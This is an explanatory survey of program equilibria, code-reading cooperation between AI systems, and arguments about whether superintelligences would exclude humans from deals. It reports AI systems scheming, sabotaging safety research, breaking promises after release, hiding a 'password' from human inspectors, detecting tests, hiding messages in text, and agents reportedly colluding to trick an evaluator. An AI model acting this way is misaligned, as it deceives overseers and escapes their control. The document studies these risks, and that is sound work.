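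Which payoffs these programs can sustain depends on whether they all read the same random sequence. If they do, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. This covers nearly everything that Tennenholtz's exact-matching programs can sustain. If each program has its own random numbers, the same result holds in games where every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in all games. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain everything that exact matching can.

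### Similar programs with opposite results

CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its budget, that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues showed that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. The reasoning is the same as for two DupocBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. If there were a short proof that both CupodBots defect, each would find it and defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

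| Pairing | Outcome | Payoffs | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | both cooperate | 2, 2 | all large enough k |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | both defect | 0, 0 | all large enough k |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | 3, −1 | every k |

Critch and colleagues conjectured the result in the last row but could not prove it. Since each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, it seems they must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument was not a proof because the proof system might treat the two actions differently, in which case exchanging them could change which proofs fit within the budget.

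Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 with a proof system that treats both actions alike. Under its axioms, the two actions stand for 0 and 1, but which is which is left open. Swapping the actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the symmetry argument works. Duclaux and colleagues proved the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result applies to their proof system, and a system without this symmetry would need a separate proof.

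DupocBot finds no proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot will defect. Each therefore takes its default action. DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's owner does better than CupodBot's, even though what each program failed to prove was true.

Even specialists can get such cases wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. In an exercise they marked as easy, they answered that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. A proof that DIMCID will defect is also a proof that "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true. So a proof of its own defection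 would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. A similar program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation, and it cooperates with a copy of itself.

### The cost of proving that a search failed

Some pairings remain undecided because a program's action may depend on another program's failure to find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that when a search through all texts of up to k characters finds no proof, proving that the search failed can take more than k characters. Their example is a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

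AntiBot can't find a proof that it defects, because it would then cooperate and the axioms would have proved something false. So its search fails and it defects. The proof that it defects must be longer than AntiBot's search limit of k characters, because AntiBot would have found any proof within that limit.

This affects programs that cooperate by default. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot at every budget, because its search for that proof fails. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its own budget of k characters, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, and such a proof has to establish that a search of the same size failed. If the proof fits within the budget, both programs cooperate; otherwise DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

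Whether the proof DupocBot needs is short enough for it to find depends on an unsolved problem in logic. For any number n, it is possible to prove from the axioms that they lead to no contradiction within n characters, but nobody knows how long the shortest such proof is. If DupocBot could find the proof it needs, there would be one of about n characters. In their experiments on how much programs must know about each other, Duclaux and colleagues assume that proofs of this kind are too long to find, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption. The unsolved problem leaves 2 of the 36 possible pairings among the eight programs in their main library undecided.

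The same problem limits the result on compatibility. PrudentBot needs a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent is DupocBot, this means proving that DupocBot's search fails. When proofs can be any length, PrudentBot can do this by using stronger axioms, which include the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. When proof length is limited, stronger axioms are no longer enough, and only a larger budget would help. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues studied, both of PrudentBot's searches have the same budget as its opponent's. It is an open question whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, with CIMCIC or even with its own copy, though in each case either both programs cooperate or both defect.

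DupocBot's cooperation with its copy doesn't have this problem, because it follows from a successful proof search. So a designer who wants other programs of similar power to be able to verify a program's cooperation should make that cooperation depend on finding a proof rather than on failing to find one.

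## Why would humans be left out of such deals?

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so an opponent can get FairBot's cooperation only by cooperating itself. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that humans cannot impose the same condition on a superintelligence, because they cannot tell whether it would keep a bargain. Humans who make a bargain anyway are like a program that always cooperates, and the best response to that program is to defect.

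Soares made this argument in 2022, saying that a superintelligence with alien goals would cooperate only when doing so got it more of what it wanted. For example, it would defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He was responding to people who knew some decision theory and often hoped that such an agent would leave humanity something, because good reasoners cooperate with each other.

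### A promise to pay after release

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which humans and an AI would both do better with a deal than without one. An AI lab has built an AI that does not care about humans but is still weak enough for the lab to shut down. A reckless competitor is two months away from a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the lab's AI too. The lab could let its AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for the AI's promise to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

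In a deal with humans, the AI acts last. By the time it has to keep its side of the deal, it is a superintelligence that nobody can punish, and the humans have nothing left to give it.

Philosophers know this structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares analyse in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the traveller, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. But once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. A traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly drive on.

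Under functional decision theory, the traveller should pay, because the driver's choice depended on what the traveller would do. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this dependence from mere correlation. Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. They may also both happen to be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still be pink. Some causal decision theorists reject this reasoning and hold that paying in the city is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different answer. But even an agent that rejects the theory can see, while still in the desert, that it would gain by binding itself to pay.

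Humans making a deal with an AI could not tell whether it would keep its side. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that the AI can make a binding commitment. But humans would hear the same assurance from an AI that was lying, or that was sincerely wrong about what it would want as a superintelligence. They could not rely on the AI to help them check, because they could not tell whether any tools it gave them for analysing its weights worked. An AI clever enough to design safeguards could also make them easy to get around later.

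Yudkowsky and Soares extend the used-car comparison by imagining a seller who can recognise mechanics, and who is honest with them but cheats everyone else. They expect a superintelligence to behave like this seller, keeping its bargains only with parties that can tell whether it will keep or break them, which they think humans can't do.

### How much humans would need to know

Soares and Yudkowsky do not quantify how well humans would have to judge. The following calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers.

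Let k be the probability that humans release the AI if it is going to keep the bargain, and b the probability that they release it if it is going to betray them. Count the whole universe as 1, and let s be the share that the bargain costs the AI. If the AI is a keeper, it can expect k(1 − s). If it is a betrayer, it can expect b. So keeping the bargain pays if

k(1 − s) > b.

| Share for humans (s) | Chance of releasing a keeper (k) | Chance of releasing a betrayer (b) | Keeper expects | Betrayer expects | Better for the AI |
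|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 | keep |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | betray |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.891 | 0.6 | keep |

The less humans ask for, the less accurate their judgement needs to be. They must be fairly good judges to ask for half the universe, but they can be poor ones if they ask for 1 per cent, since any b below 0.891 is then enough. The hitchhiker's fare is a thousandth of what is at stake, so paying is worthwhile even if the driver judges correctly only just over 50.03 per cent of the time.

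Both probabilities concern one particular AI and what humans would have done if its intentions had been different. Soares thinks that humans who looked at the code of many AIs would approve the safe ones more often than the dangerous ones. But that gives a dangerous AI no reason to keep its word if humans would have released it anyway. He imagines someone who half understands an AI's mind and sees a 50 per cent chance that it will hand over half the universe. The expected share is 25 per cent of the universe, which seems better than anything the next lab's AI would give, so this person releases it. The same person would also have released an AI that looked the same but planned to break its word. In that case b equals k, and the AI gains nothing by keeping the bargain, however little it would have to give up.

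The formula also assumes that the AI can commit its later self to a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. They think of a young AI and the superintelligence it becomes as different people, and point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. If the superintelligence decides anew whether to keep the deal, humans must predict what it will do, and they can learn little about that from the young AI's intentions, even if those are sincere.

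Another assumption is that the AI gets nothing if humans don't release it. If it can instead expect a share v of the universe without their help, perhaps by escaping, it loses less by failing to win their trust. In the first row of the table, keeping the deal is no longer worthwhile for the AI once v is above 0.25; in the last row, the threshold is 0.97. Soares thinks that a real superintelligence would hack its way past the humans holding it, which would put v close to 1 and leave nothing to negotiate.

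The formula treats half the universe as worth half as much to the AI as the whole. An AI that dislikes risk would value a small, safe share at more than its proportion of the whole. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that a sufficiently risk-averse AI might choose cooperation over rebellion for about ten cents a day. Soares's argument is about AIs that always want more, such as one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible.

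### Readable to other AIs but not to humans

If humans would release only an AI that they could read, the AI would have a reason to make itself readable. Soares accepts this, but says the AI has an even stronger reason to seem readable while planning to betray them, because it would then be released and keep everything. The better it imitates an AI that would keep the deal, the closer b comes to k. When the concession is small, such as s = 0.01, the imitation must be almost perfect for betrayal to be worthwhile. But the AI would be far more capable than the people judging it.

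Soares argues that an AI could hide things from humans without losing the trust of other superintelligences, and he gives the example of a password. The AI adds a few parts to its mind in places that humans find hard to follow. Humans examine the mind, admit that they don't understand every detail, and conclude that the AI seems to be the kind of agent that keeps bargains. Another superintelligence sees that the added parts make the AI cooperate only with someone who understands it well enough to know that its password is "potato". It says "potato", and the two cooperate. The AI defects against the humans, who don't know that there is a password.

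Other superintelligences might still refuse to deal with such an AI, either on principle or because the extra parts make its mind too complicated for them too. Soares doesn't know how much an AI would gain from concealment after these losses, but he doubts that the lost trade would be worth as much to it as the half of the reachable universe it would keep by cheating humanity. The password thought experiment assumes that an AI can hide part of its mind from every human inspector. If it can, the same AI can be readable to one party and unreadable to another, and it has a motive to arrange this.

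Soares also argues that humans who could read an AI well enough to bargain with it would not need to bargain. If they never released a betrayer, b would be zero, and the AI would gain by accepting any terms that left it something. They could keep it switched off unless it wrote code for a new AI that they could verify would use 0.1 per cent of the universe for paperclips and the rest for human purposes. Or they could use their understanding of minds to build an AI that wanted to help them instead.

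This argument is strong for a bargain over half the universe but weaker for one over a small share. Humans who would release a betrayer 60 per cent of the time could not build a safe AI by inspection, yet by the formula they could still obtain 1 per cent. Soares lists other problems they would face. They would have to check what the AI had promised as well as whether it would deliver, since its idea of a good future for humans might be piles of paperclips in roughly human shape. The next lab's AI could also offer the first one better terms than humans could.

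### Asking for a star or a planet

If small concessions require so little ability to tell which AIs will keep a deal, humans might ask for very little. A single star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, so almost any such ability would make it worth it for an AI to give one up. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become certain enough that humans had no such ability, which takes about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses. For instance, the superintelligence could study how the humans made their decision and see that they never looked at the relevant part of its mind.

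*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a deal that doesn't require anyone alive today to read an AI's code. Suppose humanity eventually builds a superintelligence that shares human goals, and then spreads through space. Matolcsi wants humanity's descendants to simulate many worlds in which an AI has just taken over. If a simulated AI changes its own code so that it leaves the humans on Earth alone, the descendants give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or puts off the change until it can find out whether it is in a simulation, they give it at most a server to run on.

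An AI that really has taken over would not know whether its world was real or a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. If it values planets equally, it should spare Earth when it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven.

Matolcsi answers several objections that Soares made in the comments on his own essay. Soares argues that the outcome may already be largely settled. If humanity would need 75 lucky quantum coincidences to survive, the worlds where it does are so rare that their inhabitants could not obtain even one star for humans in the other worlds. He also argues that the survivors may prefer to use their planets for themselves. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, and that a small group of willing people, Matolcsi included, could give up enough for the deal.

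In this plan, the descendants do the reading, with the help of superintelligences they can trust. It therefore works only if humanity had a real chance of building such systems. The plan would also secure very little for humans, who would keep Earth but live under an AI that had taken over everything else. Matolcsi warns that many people might still die during the takeover.

### Exclusion without reading code

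Ruthenis's argument in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* depends only on the powerful negotiating faster and more often. Each meeting gives those present a chance to protect their interests, so after many meetings the terms favor the parties who attended at the expense of those who rarely or never did.

Reading code is then an extreme form of fast negotiation, because it lets the parties settle terms very precisely. Ruthenis also describes an agreement that needs no messages. Police question three suspects separately before they have had a chance to agree on a story. Two of them know each other well enough to guess each other's alibis. The third does not know them well and tells a different story, which sounds like a lie. The two friends did not want to harm the third, but they could not include someone whose answer they couldn't predict. Ruthenis expects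 superintelligences to reason more and more alike, because better methods of reasoning lead to the same correct answers. Each could then work out what the others would do. Humans don't reason that way and could not reproduce that reasoning.

How much AI systems can negotiate depends partly on how people deploy them. One commenter on the essay, writing from a software engineering standpoint, describes a system that checks an intensive care patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the structure of a building. It receives only the data for each task, doesn't know who sent the request, and keeps no memory of it. Such a system would have little opportunity to bargain with anyone. The commenter does not claim that this arrangement is foolproof, and it rules out long-term memory, which *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* expects systems doing research inside AI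 companies to have because it is useful. Ruthenis also points out that systems that exchange any text could hide messages in it, for example through slightly odd phrasing or programming habits.

Ruthenis's version needs weaker assumptions than Soares's, but it also proves less. Parties who meet often can shape an agreement to suit themselves, but they may not reach one, and another commenter objects that rival colonial powers mostly fought each other. Ruthenis's version also doesn't show that the weak get nothing. If humans control something the AIs need, slow negotiation may get them bad terms, whereas in Soares's argument they get nothing because the AI has no reason to give them anything once it is free.

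### Who has to trust whom

Soares's argument assumes that a superintelligence can read humans while they cannot read it. This is worse for humans than if neither side could read the other, because the AI can tell that they were only guessing about its intentions. If it were unsure whether they had worked out its intentions, it might keep a promise that required little of it, just to be safe, but if it knows they have not, it can break the promise without risk. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni also expects that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, and use them in bargaining with each other.

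One-way reading is not fatal to every deal, because the side that acts first is the one that has to trust the other.

| Deal | Who acts last | Who must predict whom |
|---|---|---|
| Humans release the AI, and it gives them a share of the universe later | the AI | humans must predict the AI |
| The AI helps humans now, and they pay it later | humans | the AI must predict humans |
| The AI reveals a security flaw, and humans pay on the spot | neither | each side checks what it receives |

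Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes deals in which humans pay after the AI has done its part. A schemer is an AI that hides its own goals and secretly pursues them. The essay's example is a schemer in 2028 that writes all of a lab's software and quietly sabotages its safety research, but is too weak to take over. The AI expects to be replaced by a more capable successor, probably with different goals. The lab could offer to fund a foundation that will act for the AI, run by trustees who hold most of the money until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI would show how it had deceived the lab, report security flaws it knew of, or stop its sabotage.

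Humans can check some of this without understanding the AI's mind, such as whether a security flaw it reported exists. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts what humans might buy by how soon they can check it. They can confirm most evidence of misbehaviour at once, but may need months or years to tell whether research on a vague question is good. A promise not to take over is the hardest to check, because an AI can give up one means of taking over and keep another. Soares's problem therefore applies fully to that promise, even if humans pay last.

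The AI in turn has to decide whether to trust the humans. Redwood Research considers this the main difficulty, because an AI cannot hold property or sue. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that AIs are very vulnerable to being misled, because humans control so much of the information they receive. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers can plant false beliefs in an AI by training it on invented documents, or deceive it while it is running. An AI might therefore know a great deal about people in general and still be unable to tell whether a contract it was offered was real.

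The resulting problem is Soares's argument with the roles reversed. In *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, an employee of an AI lab suggests offering an AI shares in the company, to be handed over in ten years if a panel of judges finds that it behaved well. A colleague asks why they should hand over the shares, since the AI would behave just as well if they showed it forged legal papers and trained it on stories about the company honouring similar deals. A clever AI can foresee this, so it will not believe the offer, even from an honest lab.

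Some commenters on the essay thought that forging the evidence would be harder than it sounds. One cited Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a single "the" in an instruction about reading emails was enough to make a test look suspicious. Another answered that a lab can benefit from lying in a single deal but not necessarily in a long series, where it can build a reputation for keeping its word. The same commenter worried that reputation would fail when it mattered most, since early deals would probably be small and there might be very few large ones. In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, the preferred payments are those that an AI can verify at once and that humans cannot take back.

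These deals are for AIs that still need something from humans. Redwood Research limits its proposal to systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It expects a powerful AI that always wants more to ignore such an offer and try to take over. A superintelligence might be able to tell that the humans meant to pay, but it would also have to believe that they would still own what they had promised when payment was due. It could deprive them of it before then.

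## How much must AI systems know about each other to cooperate?

CliqueBot and DupocBot each receive the complete text of the program they play against. Real AI systems usually know much less about each other. One system may be able to question another without seeing its weights, or may know only that the same company trained both. The exclusion argument would be much stronger if verified deals required only a few facts than if they required complete knowledge.

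### A belief instead of the code

Duclaux and colleagues call this situation partial transparency. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but several programs may produce the same belief. If the belief always gives the actual program a probability of 1, the players are in an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever program the opponent submits, the players learn nothing from it and are in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

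A program then needs a rule for acting on a belief. In the rule Duclaux and colleagues use, the program works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed number, its caution level. For example, DupocBot might receive the belief that its opponent is another DupocBot with probability 0.7, a program that always cooperates with probability 0.15, and a program that always defects with probability 0.15. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. If it cooperates and the opponent turns out to be the defector, DupocBot's owner gets −1. This can never happen when DupocBot reads its opponent's full code.

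### Changes that the other side cannot see

Even a large amount of information can be useless for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always replace their program with one that takes any action they choose, without changing the opponent's belief. Their theorem says that if players have undetectable deviations, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game.

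The proof is short. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium.

1. A has a replacement program that defects and gives B's program the same belief.
2. B's program can respond only to that belief, so it still cooperates.
3. A now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium after all.

Mutual defection survives, as it does in every program game.

Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing. B might learn a great deal about A's program by watching it in a thousand trial runs. But if the program can detect when it is in a trial, A can submit a version that cooperates in every trial and defects in the real interaction. They point out that safety tests of AI models have the same problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

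For a deal to hold, then, B must see something that would be different if A were going to defect in that particular deal.

### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much transparency cooperation requires by working out every equilibrium of a small program game with the standard payoffs. Both players choose from the same eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, two are DupocBot and CupodBot, and the other four simulate their opponent, mainly to see how it treats unconditional cooperators and defectors. Players may also choose at random among several programs.

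Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups.

| Group | Programs the players use | Chance that both cooperate | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or mixed with the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | the unconditional cooperator (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | the unconditional defector, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

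TitForTatBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. EBot exploits programs that cooperate with an unconditional defector, but cooperates with a copy of itself.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot at least one time in nine, which deters the other from defecting. If a player mixes only DupocBot and the unconditional cooperator, they must choose DupocBot at least a third of the time, because an opponent who always defects gets a payoff of 3 from the unconditional cooperator and nothing from DupocBot.

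Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. All 1,000 of their random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the share that did so fell to 97.5 per cent.

They then reduced the transparency, measured as the share of a player's uncertainty about the opponent's program that the signal removes on average. It ranges from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three. They tried two kinds of signal. One gives more probability to programs that behave like the opponent's, and the other to programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

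| Caution level | Signal about behaviour | Signal about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. When the caution level is 0.8 and the signal is about behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Programs with a caution level of 1 need full transparency because anything less always leaves some probability on every program in the library, including the one that always defects.

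These numbers hold only for this library. Suppose we added a ninth program, an impostor that always defects but produces exactly the same signal as DupocBot, and the signal still identified the other seven programs perfectly. Transparency would be about 0.93 by the same measure, yet two DupocBots could no longer cooperate in equilibrium. Seeing that signal, a DupocBot would assign equal probability to facing a copy of itself and facing the impostor. If its caution level were 0.5 or less, it would cooperate, and a player could get 3 by submitting the impostor, which gives players who can write their own programs a strong reason to write it. If its caution level were higher, it would defect even against its own copy.

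The clean thresholds also depend on assuming that programs can't find a proof that another program's search of the same size failed. Under the opposite assumption, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels they also cooperate fully in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

### Knowing only how alike they are

Two players may be able to cooperate even if they know only how similar their programs are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied games in which each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

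In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold. The policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold and defects if the number is above it. The number is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate.

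Suppose A tries to defect a little more often by lowering its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half. The distance is now x.

- A's policy cooperates if x plus the noise is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x.
- B's policy cooperates if x plus the noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x.

With the standard payoffs, A gains 3 when B cooperates and loses 1 when A cooperates, so A expects

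3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x.

This is less than the 2 A had before. If x is 0.1, A's policy defects 20 per cent of the time and B's defects 10 per cent of the time, so A's payoff falls to 1.9. A larger cut in A's threshold, or an increase, also leaves A worse off, so it is an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to set thresholds of 0 or below, in which case they always defect.

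Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the right signal can support every outcome that full transparency can, even if it can only be 0 or 1. In the proof, the signal is 0 only if both players submitted exactly the policies that the equilibrium calls for, so whoever produces the signal must have compared the policies for the players. The paper suggests that this might be a mediator who wants the players to cooperate, or that agents might see for themselves that their policies came from the same code base. Superintelligences that used a mediator would have to trust it not to lie about the comparison.

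A measure of similarity can also help players settle on an outcome. Full transparency allows a huge number of equilibria, some much better for one player than for the other. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when the players are in identical positions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the measure meets certain conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Superintelligences with different goals and resources would not be in identical positions, so this result would not apply to them.

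Finding these equilibria by trial and error is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets −5 for mutual defection and −1 for full cooperation. In 26 runs, the networks started from random weights and took turns learning the best response to each other. They generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly unlearned part of that cooperation once they trained against each other. They still reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

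### Copies of one model

Two copies of one model may need to inspect each other very little. If copy A knows that copy B has the same weights and has received equivalent instructions, A can use its own decision to predict B's. Neither has to understand billions of weights, because those weights will probably lead both copies to the same decision.

In a program game, a player who changes programs can cause the other player's program to act differently. An agent that decides to cooperate with its copy has no such effect, and its decision is only evidence of what the copy will decide. Evidential decision theory counts that evidence as a reason to act, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's decision does not affect the copy's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking which policies designers should submit, since a designer who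 changes a policy does change the signal that the other policy receives.

Similarity can be enough for cooperation even if the agents are not exact copies. Suppose both are going to defect and A considers cooperating instead. If the probability that B would make the same switch is s, A expects 2s − (1 − s), or 3s − 1, from cooperating, which is better than the 0 from mutual defection if s is more than 1/3.

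Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason this way. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The game's payoffs put the break-even point at 50 per cent instead of a third. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

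Six of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, its highest rate, but never at 100. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score. Each figure comes from only ten samples, but the differences between the models are large.

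The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest and seldom out of concern for the other player. This tendency may grow as models become more capable. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

However, the models judged poorly whether a score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test the score came from, but this made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted these scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Some models cooperated after hearing only that a score existed but was unavailable.

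Models also overestimated how alike they were. When they read another model's answers and reasoning, they generally rated it as very similar to themselves, even on a hard exam where the two models' answers often differed. The researchers then had the models play using similarity scores computed from their actual answers. The models defected almost every time when the scores came from the exam, but obtained about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating when the scores came from tests of moral judgement or personality.

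Current models can cooperate with very little information about each other, but anyone who can forge a similarity score can exploit them. A superintelligence would presumably check where the score came from, which would require the kind of verification that similarity seemed to make unnecessary.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. The models cooperated much less in a game with more than two players. In Yudkowsky's scenario of twenty superintelligences, even if each of the other nineteen had an independent 95 per cent chance of following A's decision, the chance of all nineteen following it would be only about 38 per cent. Similarity is therefore a weak basis for a deal that fails if a single party defects.

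Similarity also fits Yudkowsky's scenario poorly because his superintelligences have different goals. It better fits a world in which many copies of a few models work for different people, which is already common. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. They don't mention the agents inspecting code.

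### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models make it possible to test program games with players that can read unfamiliar code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 239 strategies. On code with meaningless names, the most accurate model was o4-mini, at 84.2 per cent. Most models did much better when they reasoned step by step first. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. All the models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers.

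Whether 84 per cent is good enough depends on the payoffs. Let k be the probability that B cooperates after inspecting an A that will cooperate, and b the probability that B cooperates after inspecting an A that will defect. With the standard payoffs, A expects 3k − 1 from cooperating and 3b from defecting, so cooperating is better if

k − b > 1/3.

If B is equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, it must be right more than two-thirds of the time for A to do better by cooperating. At 84.2 per cent accuracy, A would expect a payoff of about 1.53 from cooperating and 0.47 from defecting. In this simple case, cooperation doesn't require near-perfect reading.

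But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a language model. A player who knew which model would read their program could test thousands of defecting programs on it and submit one that the model mistook for a cooperator. For that program, b would be close to k, and defecting would again be the better choice. Average accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence of how well a reader would do against an opponent trying to deceive it.

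Models have since become much better at reasoning about programs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean that prove Duclaux and colleagues' results, including how the programs in their library behave against each other. A misleading name or comment cannot affect such a proof, but these programs are a few lines long.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other, though they tested only Kimi K2 this way. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model each wrote a program, and the programs played a ten-move repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they collect, but lose 2 points whenever their opponent takes a coin of their colour. Each program could read the other's code while running. Between rounds, the models saw the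 previous round's code and how the games had gone.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on the opponent's past moves, as Tit for Tat does. The models themselves still read each other's programs between rounds. After the first round, only 9.9 per cent of their strategies showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

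Human programmers had a similar experience in a 2013 tournament. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code, and the organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them.

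Players can rely on history instead of reading each other's code only if they meet repeatedly and the earlier games resemble the later ones. A deal between superintelligences over the whole future would have no such precedent, so this shift away from code reading doesn't show that superintelligences could do without it.

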